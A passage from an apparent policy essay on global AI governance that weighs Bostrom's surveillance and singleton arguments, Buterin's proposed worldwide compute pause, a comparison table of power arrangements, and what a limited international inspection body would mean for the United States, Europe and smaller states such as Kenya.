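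He distinguishes two kinds of case that need different remedies. If one person could destroy a city with household materials, governments would need to watch individuals, and his "freedom tags" would serve that purpose. If the technology instead tempted powerful states to strike first, or gave each of many actors a reason to add a little to a shared disaster, governments would need effective global governance. Only the first kind would require cameras in every home. A race between a few large developers is an example of the second, and a body that inspects large data centres would be a reasonable response.

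If better methods let people train a dangerous system on a few chips, Bostrom's reasoning would favour a much stronger body than the one in the charter. Anyone who accepted that reasoning would have to choose between keeping the charter's limits and getting enough protection from such systems. Bostrom had earlier used the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. It might be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI system. A body whose members can dismiss its director is not a singleton, so it is less dangerous than Bostrom's critics fear, but it also provides less safety than his argument could require.

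Buterin has moved somewhat closer to Bostrom's position. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he prefers to start with liability rules, but if those seemed too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only if they received three signatures every week from different international bodies, at least one of which had no military links. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signatories could not keep one country's machines on while switching another's off.

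Nobody could use such a switch to punish Kenya alone, which answers one objection to chip locks. But it would also be useless against a single cheat, and hospitals and banks would lose computing power along with the developers. These drawbacks would make officials reluctant to use it, which protects people from abuse but could also delay the officials' response in a real emergency. Even an advocate of decentralisation gives international bodies a part.

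### Spreading power or blessing it

| Arrangement | Scope | Means | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | Whatever its laws and supply chains reach | Licences, control of chips, armed force | Its own voters, judges and companies |
| Two powers together | Whatever both agree on | The means of both | Each other |
| Self-regulating companies | Their own models and customers | Refusing or ending a service | Boards, rivals and home governments |
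| Open competition with defence | No common rules | Whatever each competitor builds | Everyone a little, unless one pulls ahead |
| Limited global body | A closed list | Inspection and certificates | Its members and a tribunal |

A global body would not replace the others. The United States would still have its export laws and OpenAI would still have its models, so the sensible comparison is between a world with these powers and a world with these powers plus the body. Let *p* be the chance that one state or company comes to dominate the rest for good if no body exists. Suppose the body removes a share *c* of that chance and adds a risk *b* of becoming a tyranny itself. Ignoring overlaps, it lowers the total risk if

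*b* < *c* × *p*.

If *p* is 10 per cent and the body removes a tenth of it, the body must add less than one percentage point. Nobody has a good estimate of *c*, which might even be negative. Critics who think a charter would make the leading powers' position respectable, and so harder to challenge, are in effect saying that *c* is negative.

Washington could still have issued the June order under this charter, which gives the body no authority over national export laws. But independent testers might have repeated the Amazon experiment within days and told every member whether older models could do the same. Founders could go further and adapt the Atlantic Council's idea, requiring a member that cuts others off from a model on safety grounds to give them written reasons within 48 hours, and allowing the Tribunal to publish its view. The United States could have ignored that view, but European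 governments would have had an independent finding to cite instead of only a spokesman's complaint.

The same procedure could also favor the United States. If the testers had found the bypass dangerous, an order that treated every foreigner as a risk would have gained international endorsement. Over time, governments might accept that the United States decides who gets the best models as long as it follows the procedure. Founders can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by having the Tribunal judge whether a restriction is proportionate as well as whether the danger is real.

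Governments without frontier companies have reason to complain about every arrangement in the table. After the June shutdown, European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete, and advised securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats over trade. Either course requires money or a large market. Kenya has neither, and it also lacks factories that chip makers depend on, which the Netherlands and South Korea have.

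Under the charter, Kenya would get a vote, incident reports and the right to take a case to the Tribunal, but it would have much less influence than the members with the most compute. Without the body, it has to rely on whatever Washington, Beijing or a company chooses to tell it.

Smaller countries will have more influence before the body exists than afterwards, because the founders will want their signatures. In the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they accepted inspections in exchange for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Here they could ask that any government meeting the safety standards keep its access to models on general release, and that any member cutting off that access have to justify the decision to the Tribunal.
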